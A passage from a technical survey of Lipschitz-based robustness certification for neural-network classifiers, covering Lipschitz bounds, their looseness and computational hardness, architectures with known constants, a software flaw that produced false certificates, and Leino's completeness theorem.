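# Lipschitz-based robustness certification: do its limits come from the method or from the networks being certified?

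## Certified robustness and how a Lipschitz bound supplies it

Lipschitz-based robustness certification proves that no small change to an input can alter the prediction of a classifier, usually a neural network. It uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. Dividing the winning class's lead by this bound gives a distance from the input within which the prediction cannot change. The calculation takes little more computation than the prediction itself. However, the certified distance is often much shorter than the true distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, and this gap has several possible causes.

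The need for such proofs arose when two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently found that an attacker can make a trained classifier change its answer by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice (*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to search for the right direction. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the altered input an adversarial example and the attack an evasion attack. It notes that most defences are empirical, meaning that engineers adopt them because they seem to work, and that a new attack may defeat them. A certificate is meant to cover every attack up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has tried.

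### What a certificate has to guarantee

Let F(x) be the class that a classifier assigns to an input x. The classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is less than ε. Distance is Euclidean unless stated otherwise. For two images, it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. F(x) does not have to be the correct class, so a network that mistakes a cat for a dog can still be locally robust at that image.

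A certification method takes a network, an input and a radius, and returns yes or no. It is sound if it returns yes only when the network is robust at that input within that radius. A sound method may still return no when the network is robust, and a method that always returned no would be sound. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are different properties of a network. Heavy training may make a model very hard to attack successfully without giving anyone a way to prove its robustness. A linear classifier has a simple exact formula for the distance from an input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

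The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at the chosen radius. It is also called verified robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA). If the method is sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs at which the network is both correct and robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since an input that survives every known attack may still fall to an unknown one. A gap between the two bounds may reflect weak certificates, weak attacks or both.

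### Scores, boundaries and the Lipschitz certificate

A network computes a score function f, with one real-valued output f_i for each class, and predicts the class with the largest score. The margin at an input is the top score minus the runner-up, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores are equal. With only two classes, the difference between the two scores is enough. Its sign gives the class, its absolute value is the margin, and it equals zero on the boundary.

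Robustness depends only on where the decision boundary lies, but a Lipschitz certificate also depends on the scores, and many score functions share the same boundary. For example, multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is largest, so the boundary stays where it is. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this fact in *Pay attention to your loss* to dispute the common belief that networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant must be worse classifiers. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same boundary, accuracy and true robustness, so the bound limits the slope of the score function without restricting the shape of the boundary.

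Two score functions can also make identical predictions without being rescalings of each other. For example, with inputs on a line and two classes, f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 3·max(0, x − 1) are both positive to the right of zero and negative to the left, so they make the same predictions. But f has slope 1 everywhere, while g has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 4 beyond it, so no rescaling turns one into the other.

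The Lipschitz constant measures how fast a function can change. It is the smallest K such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. For a differentiable score, it equals the maximum length of the gradient. In the example, f has constant 1 and g has constant 4.

In the two-class case, suppose x′ receives a different class from x. Then f(x) and f(x′) lie on opposite sides of zero, so they differ by at least |f(x)|. They also differ by at most K·‖x − x′‖. Hence ‖x − x′‖ ≥ |f(x)|/K, and every input closer to x than |f(x)|/K receives the same class as x. At x = 2, the score function f has a certified radius of 2/1 = 2, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The score function g has a much larger score of 5 there, but its certified radius is only 5/4 = 1.25.

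With more classes, the same argument applies to each class other than the predicted one. If the network predicts class j at x, the prediction can change to class i only once f_j − f_i falls to zero. Let K_ij be the Lipschitz constant of that difference. The certified radius is the smallest value of (f_j(x) − f_i(x))/K_ij over all i ≠ j. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this version and a cruder one that replaces K_ij with K_i + K_j, the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the two scores. The cruder version assumes that the same change to the input can make class j's score fall and class i's score rise at their maximum rates, which may not be possible.

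Many papers state the certificate with an extra factor of √2, which appears when K is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores rather than for the differences between them. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) derive this factor in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Moving the input by a distance d moves the score vector by at most K·d, so if the top score falls by a and a rival rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ (K·d)². The lead shrinks by a + b, which is at most √2·K·d, with the maximum at a = b. The guaranteed radius is therefore the margin divided by √2·K. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the general factor for the ℓp norm as 2^(1−1/p). This is √2 for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and 2 for the ℓ∞ norm, which measures changes in both input and output by their largest component, so both scores can move by the full K·d.

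Invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose a network gives a picture the scores cat 4.0, dog 2.5 and fox 1.0.

| Constants used | Cat against dog | Cat against fox | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each score difference: 5 for cat–dog, 12 for cat–fox | 1.5/5 = 0.30 | 3.0/12 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each score alone: cat 5, dog 3, fox 8 | 1.5/8 = 0.19 | 3.0/13 = 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Whole score vector: 9, times √2 | 1.5/12.7 = 0.12 | 3.0/12.7 = 0.24 | 0.12 |

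All three radii are sound, and the largest is twice the smallest for the same network and picture. In the first row, the fox limits the radius even though the dog is the runner-up, because the cat's lead over the fox can shrink faster. From here on, "Lipschitz constant" means the constant for score differences, so the certified radius is the margin divided by that constant or by an upper bound on it.

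A large margin is of little use unless the Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on that image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In a network built to have Lipschitz constant 1, the margin shrinks slowly, and the certificate guarantees a radius of about 0.24.

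### ReLU, MinMax and piecewise-linear networks

Neural networks repeatedly multiply the current values by a matrix of weights, add constants, and apply a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. The most familiar activation is ReLU, which replaces each value t with max(0, t). Networks built for Lipschitz certification more often use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs, so that (a, b) becomes (min(a, b), max(a, b)). *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) calls it MaxMin and treats it as the smallest case of GroupSort, which sorts values in groups of any size.

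ReLU and MinMax networks are both piecewise linear. A ReLU unit has two regimes: it passes its value on unchanged, or it outputs zero. Once the regime of every unit is fixed, each layer is affine (linear plus a constant), and so is the whole network. A network has finitely many units, so the possible combinations of regimes divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own affine formula. These formulas agree where regions meet, so the output is continuous even though its slope can jump there. The same argument applies to MinMax, where the regime of a pair of units is the order of its two values.

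Conversely, every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces can be represented exactly by a ReLU network. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows this, and *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) restates it in a study of how many layers such a representation needs. So if we allow networks of any size, ReLU networks can compute all of these functions and no others. MinMax adds nothing to that set, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The function g above is a ReLU network with very few units.

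### Where the certified radius falls short

Two inequalities relate the certified radius to the distance that it is meant to approximate:

**margin / computed bound ≤ margin / true Lipschitz constant ≤ distance to the decision boundary**

The first inequality is loose because of computation. Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so in practice a certifier divides by an upper bound, and a bound twice the true constant halves the certified radius. The bound must never fall below the true constant. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a standard way of estimating how far a layer can stretch its input, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. They also report a demonstration against a widely used certifier. Flaws in its software, rather than in the theorem, let it certify 98.42% of the test images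 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

The second inequality can be loose even when the constant is known exactly, because of the shape of the score function. It becomes an equality only when the score falls at the full rate K along the entire shortest route to the boundary. Starting from x = 2, g falls at rate 4 for the first half of the route and at rate 1 for the second, but the certificate is computed as if g fell at rate 4 throughout. Dividing g by 4 would reduce its constant to 1 but would also divide its margin by 4, so the radius would stay at 1.25. Only a differently shaped score function, such as f, closes the gap. The gap vanishes everywhere for the signed distance function, whose value at each input is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other.

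Tsuzuku and colleagues set out this chain in 2018, with one more link for the local constant (the steepest rate of change near the input in question), and estimated the gap at each link on a small convolutional network. After ordinary training, the computed bound was about 40 times the true constant. The remaining links, from the true constant to the nearest adversarial example an attack could find, added roughly a factor of two. After training that rewarded large certified radii, these factors fell to about 1.4 and 1.2. The figures are rough because the "true" constants were the steepest gradients a search found, and may be too low. Still, most of the gap after ordinary training came from the first inequality, and training can shrink both parts.

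A certificate can also be small because the boundary is too close to the data. No sound method can certify more than the true distance to the boundary, which for the ResNet-56 above is at most about 0.07. Training can move the boundary as well as reshape the scores. In the experiment of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the median distance at which an attack succeeded against the ordinary network was 0.97, while the median certified radius of the specially trained network was 1.02, so better certification alone could not have raised the ordinary network's median certified radius to 1.02.

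The data limit how far a decision boundary can be from the inputs. If a classifier is robust with radius ε at two inputs of different classes, those inputs must be at least 2ε apart, since otherwise some point between them would have to belong to both classes. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) cites earlier measurements of the standard image datasets, in which the classes were far enough apart for perfect robust accuracy at the radii researchers usually test.

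The loss in the second inequality is the hardest to assign. It may come from the method, which summarises an entire function by a single worst-case rate and so looks too crude to follow a complicated boundary. Or it may come from the hypothesis class, the set of functions from which the learner may choose. A learner can tighten the certificate by changing the score function while keeping the boundary, as when f replaces g, but only if the class contains a suitable replacement. On the line it does, because f is itself piecewise linear. Leino argues that in higher dimensions the class of piecewise-linear networks often contains none, and that the loss therefore comes from the networks, even when the certifier uses their exact Lipschitz constants. That claim needs a proof, and if it holds, we must still ask how much of the shortfall in real trained networks it explains.

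## Loose Lipschitz bounds and how network design removes them

Nobody knows the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary trained network, and the upper bound usually used in its place can be many orders of magnitude larger. The gap depends heavily on how the network is built, and some designs eliminate it.

### The product bound

The usual substitute treats each layer separately. If one function stretches distances by a factor of at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, applying both stretches them by at most K₁K₂. A weight matrix W stretches distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, its largest singular value. Adding biases doesn't change distances, and ReLU and MinMax both have Lipschitz constant 1, so the product of the spectral norms is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. To bound the difference between two scores, the final matrix's spectral norm is replaced by the length of the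 difference between the scores' rows in that matrix.

The product bound is too large whenever the layers don't all reach their maximum stretch together. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) illustrate this in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* with the absolute value function, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer sends x to the pair (x, −x), and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. The weights of each layer form a vector of length √2, so the product bound is 2, but |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. If x increases from 3 by a small amount d, the pair changes by (d, −d), which has length √2·d. The second unit is off, so the ReLU outputs change by (d, 0), which has length d. The second layer doesn't stretch this change, because it stretches by √2 only when both outputs change equally, and one unit is always off.

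Huster and colleagues work the example in the ℓ∞ norm, where the layers have norms 1 and 2 and the product is again 2.

No choice of weights lets a ReLU network with one hidden layer represent |x| with a product bound below 2. Let w_i be the weight into unit i and v_i the weight out of it. The slope of the output changes by v_i·|w_i| where that unit switches. The slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so the changes there must add up to 2. The product bound is ‖v‖·‖w‖, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at least the sum of all the |v_i·w_i|, and hence at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and n corners still has Lipschitz constant 1, but by the same argument its product bound is at least 2n.

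Huster and colleagues prove a similar limit for ReLU networks of any depth in the ℓ∞ norm. Along any line, the total change in slope plus the steepness at the two ends is at most twice the product bound. A zigzag with n corners therefore needs a product bound of at least n + 1. They extend the limit to the Euclidean norm using the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞. That inequality is false in general (a single column with entries 1 and 1 has ‖W‖₂ = √2 and ‖W‖∞ = 1), so their proof covers deep networks only in the ℓ∞ norm.

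In one experiment, researchers trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised large product bounds on its Lipschitz constant. Strengthening the penalty at first increased the number of certified images, but further increases only reduced accuracy. The certificates were as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests that the network could not fit the data under the penalty. But functions with small Lipschitz constants can do much better. If differently labelled examples are always more than c apart, some function with constant 2/c classifies every example correctly with a certified radius of c/2. For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.06 away, which would allow a radius of about 2. Such a function might do badly on new images, but its existence shows that the need for a small Lipschitz constant did not cause the weak certificates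 on the training images.

In ordinary networks, the product bound can far exceed the true Lipschitz constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the bound was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. The paper also constructs small examples of the causes. The function ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) is zero everywhere, but its product bound is a million. Dividing all the weights into a ReLU unit by a large number and multiplying the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but can make the product bound arbitrarily large.

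Depth increases the excess even before training. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies very wide networks with random weights and no bias terms. With d inputs and L hidden layers, the true Euclidean constant is √(d·ln(eL)), up to a fixed factor. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by only about 1.8. The same change adds nine square matrices to the product bound. With the paper's weights, each has a spectral norm near 2√2 by a standard estimate for random matrices, so the bound grows by a factor of about 11,600.

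### What it costs to do better

A piecewise-linear network has a constant gradient in each linear region, and its exact Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient. A certifier could in principle find it by checking every region, but with n units in each of h hidden layers and d inputs, the number of regions can grow like n^(hd), so this soon becomes infeasible.

No efficient algorithm can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every network, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the constant for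 every network to within a factor slightly smaller than the network's size. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.

With two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant even very roughly is NP-hard in every ℓp norm. Froese, Grillo and colleagues explain why in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Take a network with one hidden layer for which it is hard to tell whether the output is ever positive, and apply one more ReLU to that output. If the output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An estimate correct to within any fixed factor would distinguish these cases and so solve the original problem. Froese and colleagues also show that, under the exponential time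 hypothesis, listing the linear regions is essentially the best general method.

The Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be hard to compute even when the network has few inputs. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves this for ReLU networks with a single input. The proof divides a line into intervals, one for each way of assigning true or false to the variables of a logic puzzle, and makes the slope on each interval proportional to the number of conditions satisfied. Finding the steepest slope would therefore give the largest number of conditions that can be satisfied together, which is NP-hard to approximate even within a factor of 22/21.

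These results still allow bounds that are tighter than the product bound but not exact. The most important ones use semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. They use the fact that ReLU never decreases, which the product bound ignores. Kuang and colleagues give the example σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ > λ > 0 and σ is an activation function. If σ may have any slope between −1 and 1, the best possible bound is μ + λ. If its slope lies between 0 and 1, σ(μx) and σ(λx) never change in opposite directions, so the bound falls to μ.

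Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, state the condition behind the best-known semidefinite method, LipSDP. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and weight matrices W₀ and W₁, the certifier looks for a number ρ and a diagonal matrix T with no negative entries such that the block matrix

**[ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ]**

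has no positive eigenvalues (the semicolon separates its two rows). Then √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. In the |x| example, ρ = 1 and T = I turn the matrix into −vvᵀ with v = (1, −1, 1), which has no positive eigenvalues. The method therefore gives a bound of 1, which is exact.

A Lipschitz bound computed from the weights alone isn't always exact, because it leaves out the biases, the constants added in each layer. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x) has the same weights but has slope 2 between −1 and 1, where both units are active. The bound must hold for both functions, so it can't be less than 2. Kuang and colleagues prove that the gap between such a bound and the true constant can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units.

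Semidefinite methods are also slow, and Fazlyab and colleagues consider them practical only for small models. Their faster alternative, LipLT, splits ReLU(t) into t/2 + |t|/2. The first part is linear, so LipLT can multiply the weight matrices on either side before taking a norm. For one hidden layer, the bound is ½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖, which is never larger than the product bound. For |x|, the first term vanishes and the bound is again 1.

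Kuang and colleagues compared bounds and running times on a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST. The product bound was 26.78, and a fast semidefinite method reduced it to 17.88 in just under five minutes, which would raise every certified radius by about half. Rescaling the units to minimize the product took 31 seconds and gave a bound of 21.94, more than half of the reduction that the semidefinite method achieved.

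### Networks built with a known constant

The hardness results apply to algorithms that must work on any network. A designer can avoid the problem by building only networks whose Lipschitz constant is easy to find. Similarly, factoring a large number may be very hard, but anyone who made it by multiplying two primes already knows its factors. Brau and colleagues describe the most common design, a stack of layers that each have Lipschitz constant at most 1, so that the whole network does too.

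The simplest way to get such layers is to divide every weight matrix by its spectral norm. This makes the product bound 1, but the true constant may be much smaller. For example, it turns the ReLU network for |x| into one for |x|/2, whose true constant is ½. The margins shrink along with the bound, so the certificate is no better than before. For the product bound to be exact, the true constant must also stay at 1.

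The true constant depends on the gradient, which the chain rule computes backwards from the output. Each step multiplies the gradient by a transposed weight matrix or the derivative of an activation. A layer is gradient-norm-preserving if its steps do not shorten the gradient. If every layer has this property, the gradient has the same length in every linear region, and the product bound equals the true constant.

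ReLU usually fails this test because its derivative is zero for every unit that is off, which removes those parts of the gradient. Anil and colleagues proved a broader restriction for networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation acts on one value at a time, never decreases and has Lipschitz constant 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. MinMax avoids this restriction because it sorts pairs of values, so backpropagating through it only reorders the components of the gradient.

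A network with MinMax activations can compute |x| with a product bound of exactly 1. Its first layer has weights (1, −1)/√2 and maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2). MinMax sorts this pair into (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2). A second layer with weights (−1, 1)/√2 then gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. Both weight vectors have length 1, and the gradient of |x| also has length 1 on either side of zero, so the bound is tight.

Larger networks need orthogonal weight matrices. Luo and colleagues show that a matrix has Lipschitz constant 1 if its rows, or its columns, have length 1 and are at right angles. Orthogonal rows also preserve the length of every gradient passing backwards, but they are possible only if the layer has no more outputs than inputs. A wider layer can have orthogonal columns instead, but then part of the gradient may be lost. So if no hidden layer is wider than the one before it, and the network uses orthogonal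 rows and MinMax, the exact Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes is the length of the difference between their rows in the final matrix.

Ordinary training steps would soon destroy this orthogonality, so designers compute each weight matrix from other numbers that training can change freely. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The Cayley transform takes a square matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. If B has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), the result is a rotation by 90 degrees. Björck's method starts with any suitable matrix W and repeatedly replaces it with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. If s starts between 0 and √3, the result never exceeds 1, so in exact arithmetic stopping early cannot make the layer's Lipschitz constant too large.

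Designers can also keep ReLU if they bound larger blocks as a unit. Fazlyab and colleagues describe a layer of the form x − WᵀT·ReLU(Wx), whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whenever 2T⁻¹ − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. The rule comes from the semidefinite condition, but designers can satisfy it with a formula instead of running an optimiser. With one input, W = 1 and T = 2, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. It needs only one ReLU because it also passes x directly to its output. Such layers may still have true constants below 1, and Fazlyab and colleagues warn that a deep stack of them can shrink input changes too much.

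Training can also reduce the excess. Kuang and colleagues replaced ReLU with paired sine and cosine units, whose combined gradient always has length 1, and trained the network under a limit on its product bound. For most of the limits they tested, the network had a lower classification loss than four established designs, including two based on semidefinite conditions. So the product bound can work well if the architecture suits it.

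Such constraints would be of little use if they ruled out most Lipschitz functions. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks under a related norm constraint can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, given enough units.

### Bounds that come out too small

A loose bound leaves some robustness uncertified, but a bound below the true constant produces false certificates. The demonstration of false certificates on MNIST described earlier comes from Tobler, Syeda and Murray's *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which examined the software that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released with their certification method. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary trained network and repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. This left the network's behaviour and its true constant essentially unchanged,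 but the software's estimate of the constant collapsed.

The cause was a safeguard in the power method, which estimates a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by WᵀW and rescaling it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing. When the weights were tiny, this made the vector shrink at every step, which lowered the estimate. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. They also found that the software certified, at every radius, any input with equal scores for all classes. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, and an attacker who has the network can search for one.

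Fixing these errors doesn't make the power method safe, since its estimates approach the true norm from below. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches from above. This method repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the singular values. It then takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring by taking further roots. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose spectral norm is 2, the two methods give:

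| Steps | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. On a ReLU network trained with the method of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, it certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, against 95.76% for the original software. Computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a larger one trained on CIFAR-10. The proof assumes that the network's own arithmetic is exact, so rounding errors in its scores could make a certificate wrong.

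The same experiment shows that a product bound can give a nearly tight certificate after suitable training. The share of MNIST images that withstood every attack was only 1.72 percentage points above the certified share, so the two inequalities together lowered the certified share by at most that much at that radius. But training may achieve a tight certificate by giving up accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 35.95% at radius 0.141. Its layers were also of a basic type that does poorly on photographs, so the bound may not be the main cause of the low accuracy.

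### What remains when the bound is exact

Once the constant is exact, only the second inequality can make the certified radius too small. For example, a classifier can choose between two classes by the sign of the score max(x₁, x₂), which a single MinMax pair computes. The score's gradient has length 1 in both linear regions, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. At (1, 1) the score is 1, and so is the certified radius, but the nearest point on the decision boundary is the corner at (0, 0), at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41.

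Brau and colleagues note that a smooth score function equals the signed distance function near the boundary if its gradient has length 1 there. The function max(x₁, x₂) is not smooth, because its gradient changes direction abruptly at the diagonal. Recovering the missing 0.41 would require a different score function with the same boundary, and Leino asks whether the hypothesis class contains one.

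## Completeness on a hypothesis class, and why Lipschitz certification has it for Lipschitz functions

Researchers usually call a certification method complete if it certifies every robust point of every network. Lipschitz certification is not complete in this sense. For example, it is not exact for the score max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1). Leino proposes requiring only that the method be exact for at least one score function per decision boundary, and proves that Lipschitz certification meets this weaker requirement when the learner may choose any Lipschitz function.

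For the boundary of max(x₁, x₂), the better score function is the signed distance to the boundary. It equals √(x₁² + x₂²) where both coordinates are positive, and max(x₁, x₂) everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its value at (1, 1) is √2, the full distance to the boundary, so the certificate is exact. Leino's theorem extends this to every boundary that a Lipschitz score function can have.

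### Two definitions of completeness

For a radius ε, the robust region is the set of inputs at which the classifier is locally robust with radius ε, and the certified region is the set of inputs that the method certifies at that radius. Soundness means that the certified region lies within the robust region.

Take inputs on a line, two classes and ε = 1. With the earlier score f(x) = x, the certifier accepts x whenever |x| ≥ 1, and these are exactly the robust points. Now let h(x) equal x up to x = 1 and 5x − 4 beyond it, a slightly steeper version of the earlier function g. The predictions and the robust region stay the same, but the Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 5. At x = 1 the score is still 1, so the certified radius falls from 1 to 0.2. The certified region shrinks to x ≥ 1.8 and x ≤ −5. Although f and h are identical for negative x, the steep stretch on the positive side means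 that a negative input must be at least 5 from the decision boundary to be certified, instead of 1.

Strict completeness requires the two regions to coincide for every score function in the hypothesis class, so h alone is enough to violate it. Leino's Definition 2 asks for less. Write F for the predictions of a score function f, C for the certified region and R for the robust region. A method is complete on a hypothesis class if

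**for every f in the class, some f′ in the class has the same predictions as f and satisfies C(f′, ε) = R(F, ε).**

If the class contains both f(x) = x and h, the boundary at 0 passes this test because of f, and the poor certificates for h don't count against the method.

No polynomial-time method can be strictly complete on ReLU networks unless P = NP. Brau and colleagues attribute the underlying result to Guy Katz and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. Leino notes that some methods certify piecewise-linear networks exactly, but always in exponential time.

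Definition 2 avoids this obstacle because it allows the method to fail on the hard networks, as long as the class contains another score function with the same boundary. For tight certificates, the certifier must be sound on all score functions and exact on a suitable one, the class must contain that function, and the learner must find it. If the learner picks h, the looseness is due to the learner's choice when f was available, and to the class when it contains no exact alternative.

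### Earlier results: finite sets and signed distances

In their 2021 paper, Leino and colleagues proved a related theorem about finite sets of inputs. They asked whether a certifier loses anything by using the global Lipschitz constant, which covers the whole input space, instead of the local constant, which covers only the inputs within ε of the point being certified. For a fixed network, it often loses something. At x = −3, for example, h has a local constant of 1 for ε = 1, so a local certificate succeeds at that radius, while the global constant of 5 gives a radius of only 0.6.

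According to their theorem, this advantage disappears if the learner may change the network. If local constants certify a two-class network at radius ε on every point of a finite set S, then there is another score function that makes the same predictions on S and whose global constant certifies all of S at the same radius.

The proof divides the input space into Voronoi cells, one for each point of S, each containing the inputs closer to its point than to any other. Each cell takes the label of its point, and the new boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels. The new score is the distance to the nearest such wall divided by ε, with a sign that depends on the label, so it changes at a rate of at most 1/ε.

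It remains to check that the points of S are far enough from these walls. Two points of S with different labels are more than 2ε apart, because the original network is robust at both. An input on the wall between them is equally far from both, so it is more than ε from each, and no other point of S is closer. Every point of S therefore has a score above 1 in absolute value and a certified radius above ε. (The published proof quotes the separation as ε at this step, which would guarantee only half the distance needed, but the lemma it cites does give 2ε.)

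The new boundary may differ from the old one. If f(x) = x and S contains only −2 and 3, the new boundary is at 0.5, so the two classifiers disagree on every input between 0 and 0.5. The theorem therefore shows that a global constant can certify a given set of points, but not that it can certify a given boundary.

Béthune and colleagues obtain exact certificates at all inputs by using the signed distance function. Their Proposition 1 starts from a two-class classifier and constructs a score function f with the same predictions, Lipschitz constant 1, and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. The gradient points along the shortest route to the boundary, so an attacker can reach the nearest boundary point in one step by adding −f(x)·∇f(x) to x. They then apply the construction to the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for the data, and conclude that no classifier with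 the same error rate has better certificates.

Their proposition assumes that the inputs of each class form a closed set. Two disjoint closed sets can't fill a connected space such as the plane unless one of them is empty, so the result concerns classes with a gap between them, and the boundary lies midway between them. Leino's theorem starts from an existing boundary in the full input space and leaves it unchanged.

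*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with averages. It defines class stability as the expected distance from an input to the boundary, and normalized co-stability as the expected margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Class stability depends only on the predictions, while normalized co-stability also depends on the score function. Normalized co-stability is never larger than class stability, and the two are equal for the signed distance function. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the boundary is at 0, class stability is 1. Normalized co-stability is also 1 for f(x) = x, but only 0.3 for h.

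### Leino's theorem and its proof

Leino's Theorem 2 states that Lipschitz certification is complete on the class of all Lipschitz functions. The proof replaces a given classifier's scores with distances to its decision boundary, then checks how fast the new scores can change.

Let f be a Lipschitz score function with one output per class, and let F(x) be the class it predicts. Let B be the set of inputs that have differently classified inputs arbitrarily close to them. Since the scores are continuous, the top two must be equal at every input in B. (Leino's text defines the boundary by a tie between any two scores, but the proof needs a tie for first place. A tie between dog and fox doesn't matter if cat is ahead.) If the classifier predicts the same class everywhere, B is empty and constant scores are enough. Otherwise, let d(x) be the distance from x to B.

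The classifier is robust at x with radius ε exactly when d(x) ≥ ε. If an input closer than ε to x has a different class, the line segment from x to that input crosses B, so d(x) < ε. Conversely, if a point of B is closer than ε to x, then inputs from two different classes are also within ε of x, so the classifier isn't robust there.

The new score function f′ gives the predicted class a score of d(x) and every other class a score of zero. For example, if the old network classifies an input 0.3 from the boundary as a cat, the new scores are cat 0.3, dog 0 and fox 0. Away from B, the predicted class has the only positive score, so the predictions don't change. On B, all the new scores are zero and the old network also has a tie for first place, so both predictions depend on a tie-breaking rule.

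The main step is to show that the difference between any two of the new scores has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Take two classes i and j, and two inputs x and x′. The difference f′_j − f′_i equals d at inputs of class j, −d at inputs of class i, and zero at inputs of any other class. There are three cases to check.

- If neither input belongs to class i or class j, the difference is zero at both and doesn't change.
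- If both inputs belong to class j, or both to class i, the difference changes by |d(x) − d(x′)|. Let a be the point of B nearest to x′. Going from x to a by way of x′ can't be shorter than going directly, so d(x) ≤ ‖x − a‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + d(x′). Swapping x and x′ gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the change is at most ‖x − x′‖.
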